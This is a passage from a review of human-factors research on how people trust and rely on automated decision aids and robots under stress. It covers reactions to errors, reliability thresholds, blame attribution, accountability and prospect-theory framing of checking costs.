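### Danger and workload in the same experiment

Most researchers have varied either danger or demand. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2020) varied both, using nearly the same task as Karpinsky and colleagues. They told half of their 40 participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, a threat much like the one Chancey and Handley used. All participants did an easier and a harder version of the joystick task, with a warning system that was again right 70% of the time. Those who received the threat rated the risk higher, at 44 out of 60 compared with 30 for the others.

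The researchers measured several aspects of trust. The clearest result was for trust in how well the warning system performed.

| | Easier joystick task | Harder joystick task |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of repeating the experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 |

Under the lighter load, the two groups trusted the system about equally. Under the heavier load, participants facing the threat trusted it nearly six points more, so risk raised trust only when people were busy. If the finding is right, an experimenter who studied risk with an easy task would conclude that risk has no effect on trust, as happened on the virtual ramp.

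The evidence is fairly weak, however. Sato and colleagues calculated that their data were 4.6 times as likely if the effect of load depended on risk as if it did not, which is moderate support, and the change within each group was not convincing by itself. Participants also rated the two versions of the joystick task as about equally demanding, so the heavier load may not have felt heavier. They did look back from the gauges to the joystick task slightly more often in the harder version.

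Although trust ratings were higher, Sato and colleagues found no clear evidence that the threat changed how much participants looked at the gauges, how fast they responded to warnings or how many errors they made. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the checking rule. The ratings may have been higher because people who have a lot to lose and no attention to spare need the aid, and so are inclined to think well of it, while people who could easily watch the gauges themselves would not need it.

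### Which conflicts the distinction explains

The difference between danger and demand (time pressure and workload) explains much of the conflict between findings on how people behave. On Hoesterey and Onnasch's ramp and in the George Mason drone game, the stakes rose but checking or stepping in took no more work, and people did more of it. The same was true when Loft and colleagues' participants paid for their checks. When researchers cut the time or added work, people mostly relied more on the aid or caught fewer of its errors. Rieger and Manzey's experiments are the main exception, and they fit better if hurried people sometimes use their own first answer instead of the aid's.

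The rule is less useful for predicting behavior in real emergencies, because they usually make mistakes more harmful and checking harder. Smoke in the Georgia Tech building made a wrong turn seem more dangerous, but it may also have made people unwilling to stop and look for another exit. Nobody measured either effect, so the rule would fit whatever people did. Pearson and colleagues' convoy study doesn't test the rule either, because students rated both risk and workload but the researchers varied neither.

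A better test would combine the two vehicle experiments. Researchers could vary the money at stake on each mission and give participants either 12 or 25 seconds to decide, making sure that 12 seconds was long enough to use the calculator. If hurried people still weigh costs, they should check more when the stakes are high, but if they have stopped deliberating, the stakes should make little difference to how often they check.

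The rule alone does not explain some other results. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could not check the robot's answer because the marked photograph was gone. The rule correctly implies that they had no check worth making, but it does not explain why they switched to the robot's answer as often as they did. Johnson's result fits the rule only with the added assumption that a second look does more harm than good.

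The rule also can't explain why trust ratings changed in opposite directions in Monterey and Beijing, because it predicts neither change for any values of L and c.

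## How reliable the aid is and how visible its errors are

The checking rule treats an aid's reliability as a number its user knows. In practice, users have to estimate it from the answers they see, and they don't give those answers equal weight. Suppose a program in a parcel depot assigns forty parcels correctly and then assigns a large crate to a bicycle courier. The clerk may hardly have noticed the forty correct answers but will remember the error.

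Many experiments have tested whether errors reduce trust, but few have tested whether stress changes how strongly people react to them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people under no particular stress.

### What one error does to trust

In an early experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in its automatic controls after every trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. The drops may have been large because faults were rare, with only two in 50 trials.

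In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tested an aid that made errors much more often. It was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The 75 participants saw 150 pictures for two seconds each and later had to pick out the familiar picture in each of 40 pairs. For each pair they chose alone, saw the aid's advice, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a 100-point scale.

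| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the participant's own answers were the same, an error lowered trust about three times as much as correct advice raised it (3.7 against 1.2, or 4.2 against 1.6). At those rates, an aid has to be right roughly three-quarters of the time for trust not to fall. Final trust ratings were 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

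This asymmetry could arise even if people don't overreact to errors. Suppose someone estimates an aid's reliability and, after each case, moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 100% if the aid was right or towards 0% if it was wrong. If the estimate is 75%, a correct answer raises it by 2.5 points and an error lowers it by 7.5, which is the same three-to-one ratio. At 95%, the ratio is nineteen to one. A single error can therefore outweigh many correct answers simply because the user already expected the aid to be right.

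On this account, people with a better aid should react more strongly to each error because they expect more of the aid. Yang, Schemanske and Searle found no reliable difference, but with about 25 people per group, they could have missed one.

Some of the other differences are harder to justify. When participants had first chosen the right picture and the aid was wrong, their trust in it fell by 5.0 points if they switched to a wrong answer but only 3.7 if they kept the right one, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. But it was reasonable for trust to rise more when the aid was right and the participant had been wrong, since an aid that is right only when its user is right doesn't help.

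### Errors on tasks that people find easy

Participants in that experiment received feedback on every trial. Without feedback, people can react only to the errors they recognise, which are mostly on cases they could have judged correctly themselves.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with an automated aid. The students at first assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

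*Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006) varied which errors people saw. Participants again searched for targets with an aid, which made errors on easy cases for some people and only on difficult cases for others. Those who saw it fail on easy cases trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more often on the difficult cases, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall.

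Their inference would usually be sound if the adviser were human. A trainee who can't find a soldier standing in an open field will probably not find one in a thicket. But the cases that are hard for a machine may differ from those that are hard for people, so an error that looks absurd to a person may reveal little about how the machine handles cases people find hard.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a similar reluctance in forecasting. Participants watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose which forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human.

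An error's effect on trust can therefore be quite different from the direct damage it does. An obvious error does little direct damage because the user rejects it, but it can make the user reject good advice later, whereas a hidden error misleads the user without reducing trust. If an operator's trust in an aid has never fallen, the aid may be very good, or its errors may be hard to see.

### When the error happens

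*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of a single error on trust. Each of the 364 participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social-media moderator protecting children, and watched an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one mistake, flagging a harmless image as dangerous, while the rest saw no mistake. The mistake came on the first image, the last or a random one in between, and other people had rated it beforehand as severe or minor.

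Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. One participant commented, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Freel and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to recent events. But people who saw the mistake first also had thirteen correct answers to regain their trust, while those who saw it last rated the system before seeing any more correct answers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing everyone thirteen more correct answers after the mistake, or by collecting their ratings a day later. The combined effect of severity and timing was less certain (p = .08) when the analysis left out people who had seen no mistake.

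Research on driving suggests that trust can recover after an error. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, found that trust in an automated car fell after a malfunction and returned as the car drove on without further errors. In one of their studies, trust did not fall among people who had received clear information about the system before driving. However, Xu and Howard (2020), in *How much do you Trust your Self-Driving Car?*, had people make a series of decisions under a time limit in a simulated car, and found that a mistake by its AI at the start significantly affected their trust.

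### When an aid gets worse

If one error can do so much damage, we would expect people to quickly abandon an aid that becomes much less reliable. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with an AI's advice over 30 trials. For one group, the advice was right 80% of the time in the first 20 trials and 20% of the time in the last ten.

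In the ten trials before the change, people in this group made good final choices 70% of the time. In the five trials after it, they did so 21% of the time, about what they would have scored by following all the advice. The rate then recovered only to 33%. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get reliably worse, so the drop came from how they used the AI. Of the 48 people who had done well enough before the change to allow a comparison, only four got back to 90% of their earlier performance by the end.

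These people had already seen the AI make several mistakes, so another one surprised them less than it would have surprised someone who thought the AI was nearly perfect. This may be why they were slow to notice that it had become much worse. They also had only ten trials to notice the change.

Abandoning a bad aid is only useful if people still follow good advice. Liu also reanalysed a study in which 244 people judged works of art. Wrong advice from the AI reduced their accuracy from 51% to 34%. People who were more accurate when the advice was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Among 223 people with dermatology experience, wrong advice about skin conditions reduced accuracy by less, from 51% to 44%, but the tasks were too different to compare directly.

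In Peters and Scharlau (2025), *Interacting with fallible AI*, 131 participants sorted abstract figures or told real pictures from fake ones, first alone and then, in a second session, with advice from an aid. The aid's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in three steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. Participants' ability to tell the categories apart, on a scale where 0 means guessing, fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 and then returned to 2.0. The period of poor advice apparently did no lasting harm to how well they used the aid.

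Peters and Scharlau told half the participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. This did not clearly protect them from wrong advice, and they gained slightly less from correct advice than the others. The trust ratings are harder to interpret because the article's abstract reports that trust rose after the decline in quality, while its results section reports that it fell.

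The "AI" in this experiment was a script, and Freel and colleagues also chose in advance where their system would make errors. Both experiments therefore show how people react to errors they attribute to AI, but not how often current AI systems make such errors or how easy those errors are to spot.

### How unreliable is too unreliable?

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that an aid has to be about 70% reliable before it helps. Below that, people tended to do worse with an aid than without one. Yang, Schemanske and Searle cite this estimate as their reason for testing no aid below 70%.

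An average across experiments doesn't have to apply to any particular user, however. Let h be the share of cases that a person gets right alone and r the aid's reliability. Suppose the person switches to the aid's answer in a fixed share s of disagreements, whether or not the aid is right. Switching helps when only the aid was right and hurts when only the person was. The difference between the shares of these two kinds of case is r − h, so the person's final accuracy is

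h + s(r − h)

The aid helps whenever it is more reliable than the person. With a switch rate of 60%, an aid that is right 70% of the time raises the accuracy of someone who is right 65% of the time to 68%. It lowers the accuracy of someone who is right 85% of the time to 76%.

People can also benefit from an aid that is less reliable than they are if they reject its errors more often than its correct answers. Peters and Scharlau's participants could do this. According to the published counts, they were right about 66% of the time without advice. When the advice contradicted their earlier answer, they switched to it in 74% of the cases where it was right and 35% of those where it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, the advice would have helped them as long as it was right more than about 48% of the time:

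| | Calculation | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected by advice that is right 60% of the time | 0.74 × 0.34 × 0.60 | 15% |
| Right answers lost to the same advice | 0.35 × 0.66 × 0.40 | 9% |

The measured performance is consistent with this. During the bad spell, when the advice was right 60% of the time on average, participants still did better than they had alone, scoring between 1.3 and 1.4 on the same scale, compared with 0.95. But they had already practised in the first session, and some would have changed their answers without any advice, so both the calculation and the comparison probably overstate the aid's benefit.

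The 70% figure is thus a reasonable rough guide. The threshold is higher for skilled people and lower for people who can tell when the aid is wrong. Stress could lower it by making people worse at the task, since even a mediocre aid may then help them. Stress could raise it if it mainly makes people worse at spotting the aid's errors.

### One faulty drone among four

Operators often use several aids at once, and distrust of one can spread to the others. Keller and Rice called this a "pull-down" effect and said people who show it have system-wide trust, meaning they judge a group of aids as a single thing. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) also describe a tendency to trust a system broadly instead of judging each component, in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*.

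Shaw's report on the George Mason research includes an experiment in which 161 students each supervised four drones that flew to targets and labelled the vehicles there as friendly or enemy. Students could accept a label or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. Half the students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every response, while the rest received no information about accuracy.

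Students who had a faulty drone and no information gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked the photographs about equally often for each. They apparently didn't work out which drone was making the mistakes. Students who had the information correctly rated the faulty drone lower than the others, but they performed only slightly better than the uninformed students, and the pull-down effect on performance largely remained. Because the informed students had both the accuracy figures and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two changed their ratings.

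Treating the drones alike was also reasonable, because they looked the same and did the same job. Outside the laboratory, a fault in one machine is often a reason to suspect others of the same model. Shaw suggests testing a mixed group of drones, which people might find easier to judge separately. McGuire and Bernkopf's participants followed the better of their two AI partners more often, so people can tell two aids apart, at least when the aids have different names and take turns.

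### Whether stress changes the reaction to errors

There are two opposing predictions about how stress affects people's reactions to errors. The first, which extends the argument from weakened deliberation, is that stress uses up the attention people need to notice an aid's results. They then learn more slowly, hold on to their initial expectations, and keep using a bad aid. The second is that stress makes errors more alarming. A frightened person may treat one mistake as a sign that the aid will fail when it matters most, and so stop using even a good aid.

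The simple learning rule from earlier shows how the predictions differ. Suppose everyone starts by expecting an aid to be right 90% of the time. A calm person moves this estimate 10% of the way towards each result. Someone whose learning has slowed moves it only 3% of the way, and someone who finds errors alarming moves it 10% after a correct answer but 30% after an error. These step sizes are invented for illustration. After 20 cases, the average estimates would be:

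| Aid's actual reliability | Calm | Slower learning | Alarming errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| 60% | 64% | 76% | 34% |

A calm person ends up rating the good aid 26 points above the bad one. Slower learning narrows that gap to 14 points, and alarm widens it to 42. An experiment therefore needs both kinds of aid, because with only a good one, slower learning would look the same as no effect of stress.

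McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment had both, but its null result on the gap between the two partners supports neither prediction. The two effects could also occur together and partly cancel each other out.

In *The Effects of Task Difficulty and Stress on Trust*, Monroe and Vangsness (2022) put people under time pressure in mazes of varying difficulty, with a navigation aid that varied in reliability. The abstract reports that both difficulty and stress significantly affected trust in the aid, but doesn't give the direction of either effect. Even a clear fall in trust under stress wouldn't show which prediction is right, because people might trust any aid less when hurried. Telling which is right would require evidence that stress changed how much trust people lost after an error.

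Monroe and Vangsness also found that participants were slightly less likely to follow an aid that corrected itself. A correction is helpful, but it also reveals an error that the person might otherwise have missed, so this is another example of a visible error making people less willing to follow an aid than a hidden one would.

Satterfield's second study tested more directly whether people's experience with automation has a different effect when the risk is higher. Trust fell when people had seen the automation fail in training, but the dissertation's abstract doesn't report whether risk changed that effect.

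Failures in training resemble a common situation outside the laboratory, where operators mostly learn how good an aid is on ordinary days, before any emergency. Stress during the emergency can't slow that earlier learning, though it may affect whether operators remember it and act on it. An operator who saw the aid fail in training might therefore stay cautious in an emergency, even if they would have been too stressed to notice the same failures for the first time.

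A conference abstract slightly supports the idea that people under stress keep using a bad aid. In *Effects of Time Pressure, Cognitive Anchoring, and Social Priming on Trust*, Sullivan (2021) used an online investment game and reported that stressed people adjusted their standards for a computer's performance more readily than unstressed people. If they lowered their standards, they would tolerate a poor aid for longer. But they might do so even if they had noticed every mistake, which is different from failing to learn that the aid is poor.

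The two roles in Freel and colleagues' study differed in how much danger was described to participants, so they test described danger rather than stress. Compared with no mistake, a severe mistake on the last image lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 points in the social-media role. Only the military difference was statistically significant, and Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive errors less when the stakes are high. But their overall analysis found no reliable difference between the roles in how people responded to mistakes, and each combination of conditions had only about 23 people, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.55 could easily be due to chance.

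In the Georgia Tech evacuation studies, people reacted more strongly to bad guidance in the virtual maze's simulated emergency, which fits the alarm prediction. People in the smoke-filled hallway obeyed the robot, which fits slower learning better. But most of them had noticed the robot's mistake, so if stress did affect them, it probably did so after they had learned about the error.

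## Who gets the blame when the aid is wrong

How people react to an aid's error depends partly on what they think caused it. Psychologists call this explanation an attribution. People can attribute a failure to the aid, to themselves or to the circumstances, and they can see the cause as lasting or temporary.

Suppose a dispatcher uses a program to route ambulances during a flood. The program sends a crew over a bridge that is under water, and the crew has to turn back. The dispatcher could explain the failed route in several ways, and each explanation would affect the next call differently.

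| Where the fault lies | If the cause is lasting | If the cause is passing |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Its map ignores floods, so the dispatcher stops using it until the water goes down | It was restarting after a power cut, so the dispatcher returns to it once it is running |
| The dispatcher | They don't know the district well enough to spot a bad route, so they keep following the program | They mistyped the address, so they keep using the program but type more carefully |
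| The circumstances | Roads are flooding faster than anyone can report, so the dispatcher doubts every route and radios crews to check | The bridge flooded a minute after the program chose it, so the dispatcher carries on as before |

Stress could therefore change reliance on the aid by changing how people explain its errors. *Beyond Simple Pessimism* (Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards, 1993) found that angry people tended to hold other people responsible for ambiguous events, while sad people tended to hold the situation responsible. An angry dispatcher might similarly blame the program, but that research involved no automation.

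None of the main experiments on blame and automation, from Lee and Moray's in 1994 to one by Kox and colleagues in 2025, compared stressed people with calm ones. Blame could plausibly change the size or direction of stress's effect on trust, but nobody has established that it does.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), Lee and Moray again used their simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. They generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and took over when their confidence was greater. Some also had a standing preference for manual control.

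On this account, operators who blame the aid for a failure lose trust in it, while those who blame themselves lose self-confidence. Stress can lower both, so its effect on reliance depends on which falls further. The ratings below, out of 100, are invented to illustrate this.

| | Trust in the aid | Self-confidence | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60 | 65 | Manual control |
| Stress mainly lowers self-confidence | 55 | 40 | The aid |
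| Stress mainly lowers trust | 35 | 60 | Manual control |
| Stress lowers both equally | 45 | 50 | Manual control |

In the second row, trust falls but the operator starts using the aid. A researcher with only the trust ratings would have predicted the opposite.

This could explain the result in Beijing, where stressed participants trusted NAO less but did not reliably accept its advice less often. Some of them said they doubted themselves, and if their self-confidence fell about as far as their trust, their reliance would have stayed the same. The explanation fits the Monterey result less well, because stressed participants there trusted both AI partners more without relying on them more. Their self-confidence would have to have risen too, and facing an unfriendly panel seems unlikely to raise it.

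The source of the stress may determine whether people lose more confidence in themselves or in the program. A dispatcher has reason to doubt themselves after making a serious mistake, and to doubt the program after seeing it miss an obvious flood. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate their confidence in themselves and in the program before and after a stressor, then checking whether the difference between the two ratings predicts who uses the aid.

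### What people hear about the cause

Bisantz and Seong (2000), in *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids*, tested whether the stated cause of a military decision aid's failures affects how much people trust and use it. They compared failures attributed to sabotage, failures attributed to a hardware or software fault, and failures with no stated cause. The results suggested that the stated cause can affect both trust and use, although they reported only "some support" for the theory behind the experiment.

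Sabotage should worry an operator more than a worn-out part, because a saboteur, unlike wear, can time a failure for the worst moment and may have tampered with other things too. An attack that frightens the operator therefore also gives them a reason to suspect the aid.

Suspicion may make little difference if people have no time to act on it. In a simulation of military command and control, Fields (2001) found that a perceived attack on the information system did not change how much participants relied on it. Participants said they had been too busy to contact a source that could verify the information, or had forgotten that they could.

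An aid can also display an explanation of its errors. In *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019), 147 people played an online game in which they classified images over five rounds with an automated target detector. Participants chose how many images to leave to the detector, and their pay depended on the combined score. After each round, they saw a message acknowledging the detector's errors. The message began "I was not able" for one group and "The developers were not able" for another. For a third group, it attributed the errors to a third-party algorithm.

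Participants judged the detector more favourably when the message blamed the detector itself than when it blamed the developers. Khan and Buck conclude that people treat an automated system as separate from its developers. A simpler explanation may be that "the developers were not able" sounds like an excuse, and people dislike excuses.

The wording changed what participants said about the detector but had no detectable effect on how many images they left to it. The detector's reliability affected both. Participants had five rounds to judge its performance, so a sentence about the cause of its errors may have done little to help them decide how many images to leave to it next. Such a sentence might matter more after a single failure in an emergency, when people have no other results to go on.

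Separate studies of a drone system in the same research programme varied how much danger the scenario described. People given a high-risk scenario expected to feel more nervous and more resentful than those given a medium-risk or low-risk one. Resentment usually has a target, so danger might make people more ready to blame someone or something. Testing this would require one experiment that varies both the danger and the stated cause.

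How much an aid does by itself also affects who gets the blame. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, found that people gave a robot more credit and blame when it was more autonomous, and gave less to themselves and other participants. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot any less.

Kim and Hinds's results, combined with Lee and Moray's account, suggest that an error by a highly autonomous aid should reduce later reliance more than the same error by a simple one. Users of the autonomous aid would lose trust in it but keep their self-confidence, whereas users of the simple aid would take some of the blame and lose both trust and self-confidence. However, Kim and Hinds measured blame, not reliance, and nobody has tested the whole sequence from autonomy to blame to later reliance under stress.

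### Mistakes, broken promises and deliberate choices

Researchers often divide a partner's trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (concern for the other person's interests) and integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts). It would be reasonable to respond differently to a failure of each kind. For example, better equipment may fix a lack of ability, but it won't help if the partner has other priorities.

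Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), compared the three kinds of failure in a game played for real money. Each of the 44 participants started with $50 and had a human or a small humanoid robot as a partner. In each of five rounds, the participant lent the partner between $1 and $13. The partner collected boxes in a virtual maze to increase the sum, then returned some of it.

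The partner let the participant down in rounds three and four. In the ability condition, it ran into buildings and went into areas with no boxes. In the benevolence condition, it mainly collected boxes whose value only it could keep. In the integrity condition, it performed normally but returned less than it had promised. The participant received the same amount of money in all three conditions, so only the apparent reason for the failure differed.

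Poor performance in the maze lowered ratings of the partner's ability more than the other two kinds of failure did. Ratings of benevolence and integrity fell about equally after all three. The kind of failure had no detectable effect on how much participants lent so, as in the target-detection game, it affected ratings but apparently not behaviour.

Participants lent more to the robot than to the human after being let down. They may have felt that a robot can't betray anyone, which Alarcon and colleagues suggest as an explanation for a similar but uncertain pattern in the integrity ratings. But they may also have lent more because the robot stood on a desk beside them while the human partner was in another room, or because a robot has no obvious use for money. The experiment divided 44 people among six groups, about seven per group. Alarcon and colleagues call it underpowered, so it could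 easily have missed an effect of the type of failure on lending.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) put the failure in a more dangerous setting. In a computer simulation, 44 students scouted for enemy troops while following a virtual soldier or a four-legged robot that was supposed to detect explosives. Partway through each of two missions, an explosion meant to startle the students went off a few metres ahead, without causing harm.

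The partner then explained what had happened. In one mission, it said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route, knowing it was dangerous, because they were losing time. Participants rated their partner from 1 to 5 at three points.

| Aspect of trust | Explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
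|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Deliberate choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Deliberate choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Deliberate choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The weak-sensor explanation almost completely restored perceived benevolence and integrity, and partly restored perceived ability. After the deliberate-choice explanation, perceived ability recovered somewhat, but perceived benevolence fell further. The pattern was the same for the soldier and the robot.

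These reactions make sense as judgements of character, but they are a poor guide to safety. A partner that missed one explosive because of a weak sensor may well miss the next for the same reason, while one that takes risks to save time could at least be told to put safety first. Yet participants rated the partner's ability higher after hearing about the sensor than before.

Some participants seem to have distinguished the robot from its sensors. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." They could then blame the sensor and still think well of the robot, although a robot without a working sensor is no better at finding explosives. The wording may also have helped, because the sensor message included "I failed to advise you correctly", while the other message mentioned the danger but contained no admission of fault.

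Every participant experienced the explosion in both missions, so the experiment can't show whether fright changed how they responded to the explanations. It also didn't measure reliance, because Kox and colleagues told participants to stay close to the partner. The closest measure was a question about whether they would take the partner on another mission, and the answers did not differ reliably between the two explanations.

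### When the aid departs from the plan

People may also blame an aid that has made no error. In an emergency, conditions change quickly, and a capable aid may abandon a plan for good reasons that its user can't see.

In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 participants followed a robot through a virtual military mission to reach a drop zone before a supply helicopter. They had learned a route across a bridge, but during the mission the robot left that route because the river had dried up, which participants couldn't yet see. For half of them, the robot gave regular spoken updates and explained the detour, while for the rest it left the route without speaking.

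Right after the turn, participants who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. Ratings fell after the silent detour but held steady after the explained one. The robot's talking alone probably doesn't explain this, since it had also given updates during training, when the two groups' ratings did not differ. Listening to the robot did not increase participants' reported workload.

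Kox and colleagues then told half the participants that the shortcut had saved two minutes, and the other half that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed. Ratings were 1.6 points higher after success than after failure. The explanation did not reduce this difference, although people who had heard it rated the robot 0.8 points higher overall.

The robot had made the same decision in both cases, so participants were partly judging it by luck. This was somewhat reasonable, because a robot that reports a dry riverbed and leads its team into quicksand has misjudged something. Yang, Schemanske and Searle's picture-recognition task gives a clearer case. Participants who gave up a correct answer for the aid's wrong one could have blamed themselves for listening, but they lowered their ratings of the aid more than those who had ignored it.

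Both outcomes were only text on a screen, and all participants worked against the same deadline. If bad outcomes matter this much in a simulation, they might matter more when people get hurt. Many emergencies will end badly for reasons that have nothing to do with the aid, so users could lose trust in it even if it performed as well as anyone could expect.

### Having to answer for the decision

People who expect to answer for a decision may change their behaviour before anything goes wrong. They may check the aid more carefully, because "the computer told me to" is a weak defence if the evidence against it was on the next screen. Or they may follow the aid to avoid blame, because a mistake would look worse if they had overridden it.

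The best-known experiment suggests that people check an aid more when they are held accountable for how well they do. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave participants a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the problems that the aid failed to report than the others did. They also followed its wrong instructions less often when other instruments contradicted it.

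Similarly, an earlier study of professional pilots, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), found that those who felt more accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more.

What people are held responsible for probably matters as much as whether they are held responsible at all. Skitka and colleagues' participants benefited when they were responsible for accuracy or for the whole task, and they had reliable instruments to consult. A dispatcher whose manager reviews only response times, for example, has a reason to check the aid less.

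Whether following an aid protects someone from blame depends on how others assign it. Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI system and thinks there is a 60% chance that their own answer is right and a 40% chance that the system's is. If both kinds of mistake bring the same blame, the doctor should override the system. But if a mistaken override brings twice as much blame as mistakenly following the system, the expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following. The doctor can then reduce their expected blame by giving the patient the treatment they think is probably wrong.

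There is some evidence that people divide blame unequally. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, they held the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the doctor's liability. The participants were judging someone else's decision, so the study shows that following AI advice can reduce blame, but not that doctors follow it for that reason.

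Greater danger alone would not change the doctor's choice in this example. If the possible harm doubles, the blame for each mistake doubles, and following the system still brings less blame. Danger would matter if it changed the ratio of blame between the two mistakes, for instance because investigators of a disaster always ask why someone ignored a warning. It could also matter if fear makes people think more about blame and less about the patient.

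An experimenter could test this by telling some participants that reviewers will examine every case where they override the aid, and others that reviewers will examine every case where they follow it. If people try to avoid blame, those whose overrides will be reviewed should follow wrong advice more often. Stressing half of each group would show whether stress increases that difference.

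## How losses are framed and who bears them

People's choices can depend on how someone describes a cost, even if the cost stays the same. A print shop can promise its manager a €100 bonus for each job done in the right colour, or pay the €100 in advance and take it back if the colour is wrong. The manager ends up with the same money either way, but may think of the €100 paid in advance as something to lose. Psychologists call this difference in description framing.

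The usual explanation is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, such as what they already have or what they expected. A loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good (loss aversion). Each further euro matters less than the one before, so a loss growing from €10 to €20 feels worse than one growing from €110 to €120 (diminishing sensitivity). People also give unlikely outcomes too much weight and likely ones too little (probability weighting).

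Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the size of these effects from the choices of 25 graduate students. For the median student, the felt value of an amount x was

x^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss

The exponent produces diminishing sensitivity and the factor of 2.25 produces loss aversion. The weight that the student gave to a probability p was

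w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 10% chance of a loss therefore counted as about 17%, and a 90% chance of a gain as about 71%.

### The same check as a gain and as a loss

Suppose the manager uses a colour-matching program that is right 90% of the time. An error costs the manager the whole €100. A test print costs €8 and reveals any error. By the checking rule, the test print is worth making because it avoids an average loss of €10.

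Leaving out probability weighting and loss aversion for the moment, the formula gives these felt values:

| How the manager sees it | Make the test print | Accept the program's answer | Preferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | A sure €92, felt as 53.5 | A 90% chance of €100, felt as 51.8 | Test print |
| Losses | A sure loss of €8, felt as 6.2 | A 10% chance of losing €100, felt as 5.8 | No test print |

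The preference reverses because a €100 loss is 12.5 times as large as an €8 loss but feels only about nine times as bad. Loss aversion makes no difference here, since it multiplies both felt losses by 2.25.

If probability weighting makes the 10% chance of losing €100 count as 17%, its felt loss rises from 5.8 to 9.8, and the manager prefers the test print in the loss frame too.

The manager could also earn €50 for a right colour and pay €50 for a wrong one. Loss aversion now matters, because accepting the program's answer could bring either a gain or a loss. The formula gives the most that the manager would pay for a test print in each case:

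| Pay for a right and a wrong colour | Without probability weighting | With probability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| €100 and nothing | €11 | €32 |
| Nothing and −€100 | €7 | €13 |
| €50 and −€50 | €18 | €36 |

The exact amounts depend on estimates from a few students, but the order is informative. Checking is less attractive than in the first row when everything is described as a loss, and more attractive when a possible loss is mixed with a possible gain. An experimenter who introduces losses could therefore find either more or less checking, and both results would be consistent with the theory. The theory also doesn't determine which reference point a person will use. A manager who never thought of the advance as their own money may still see it as a gain.

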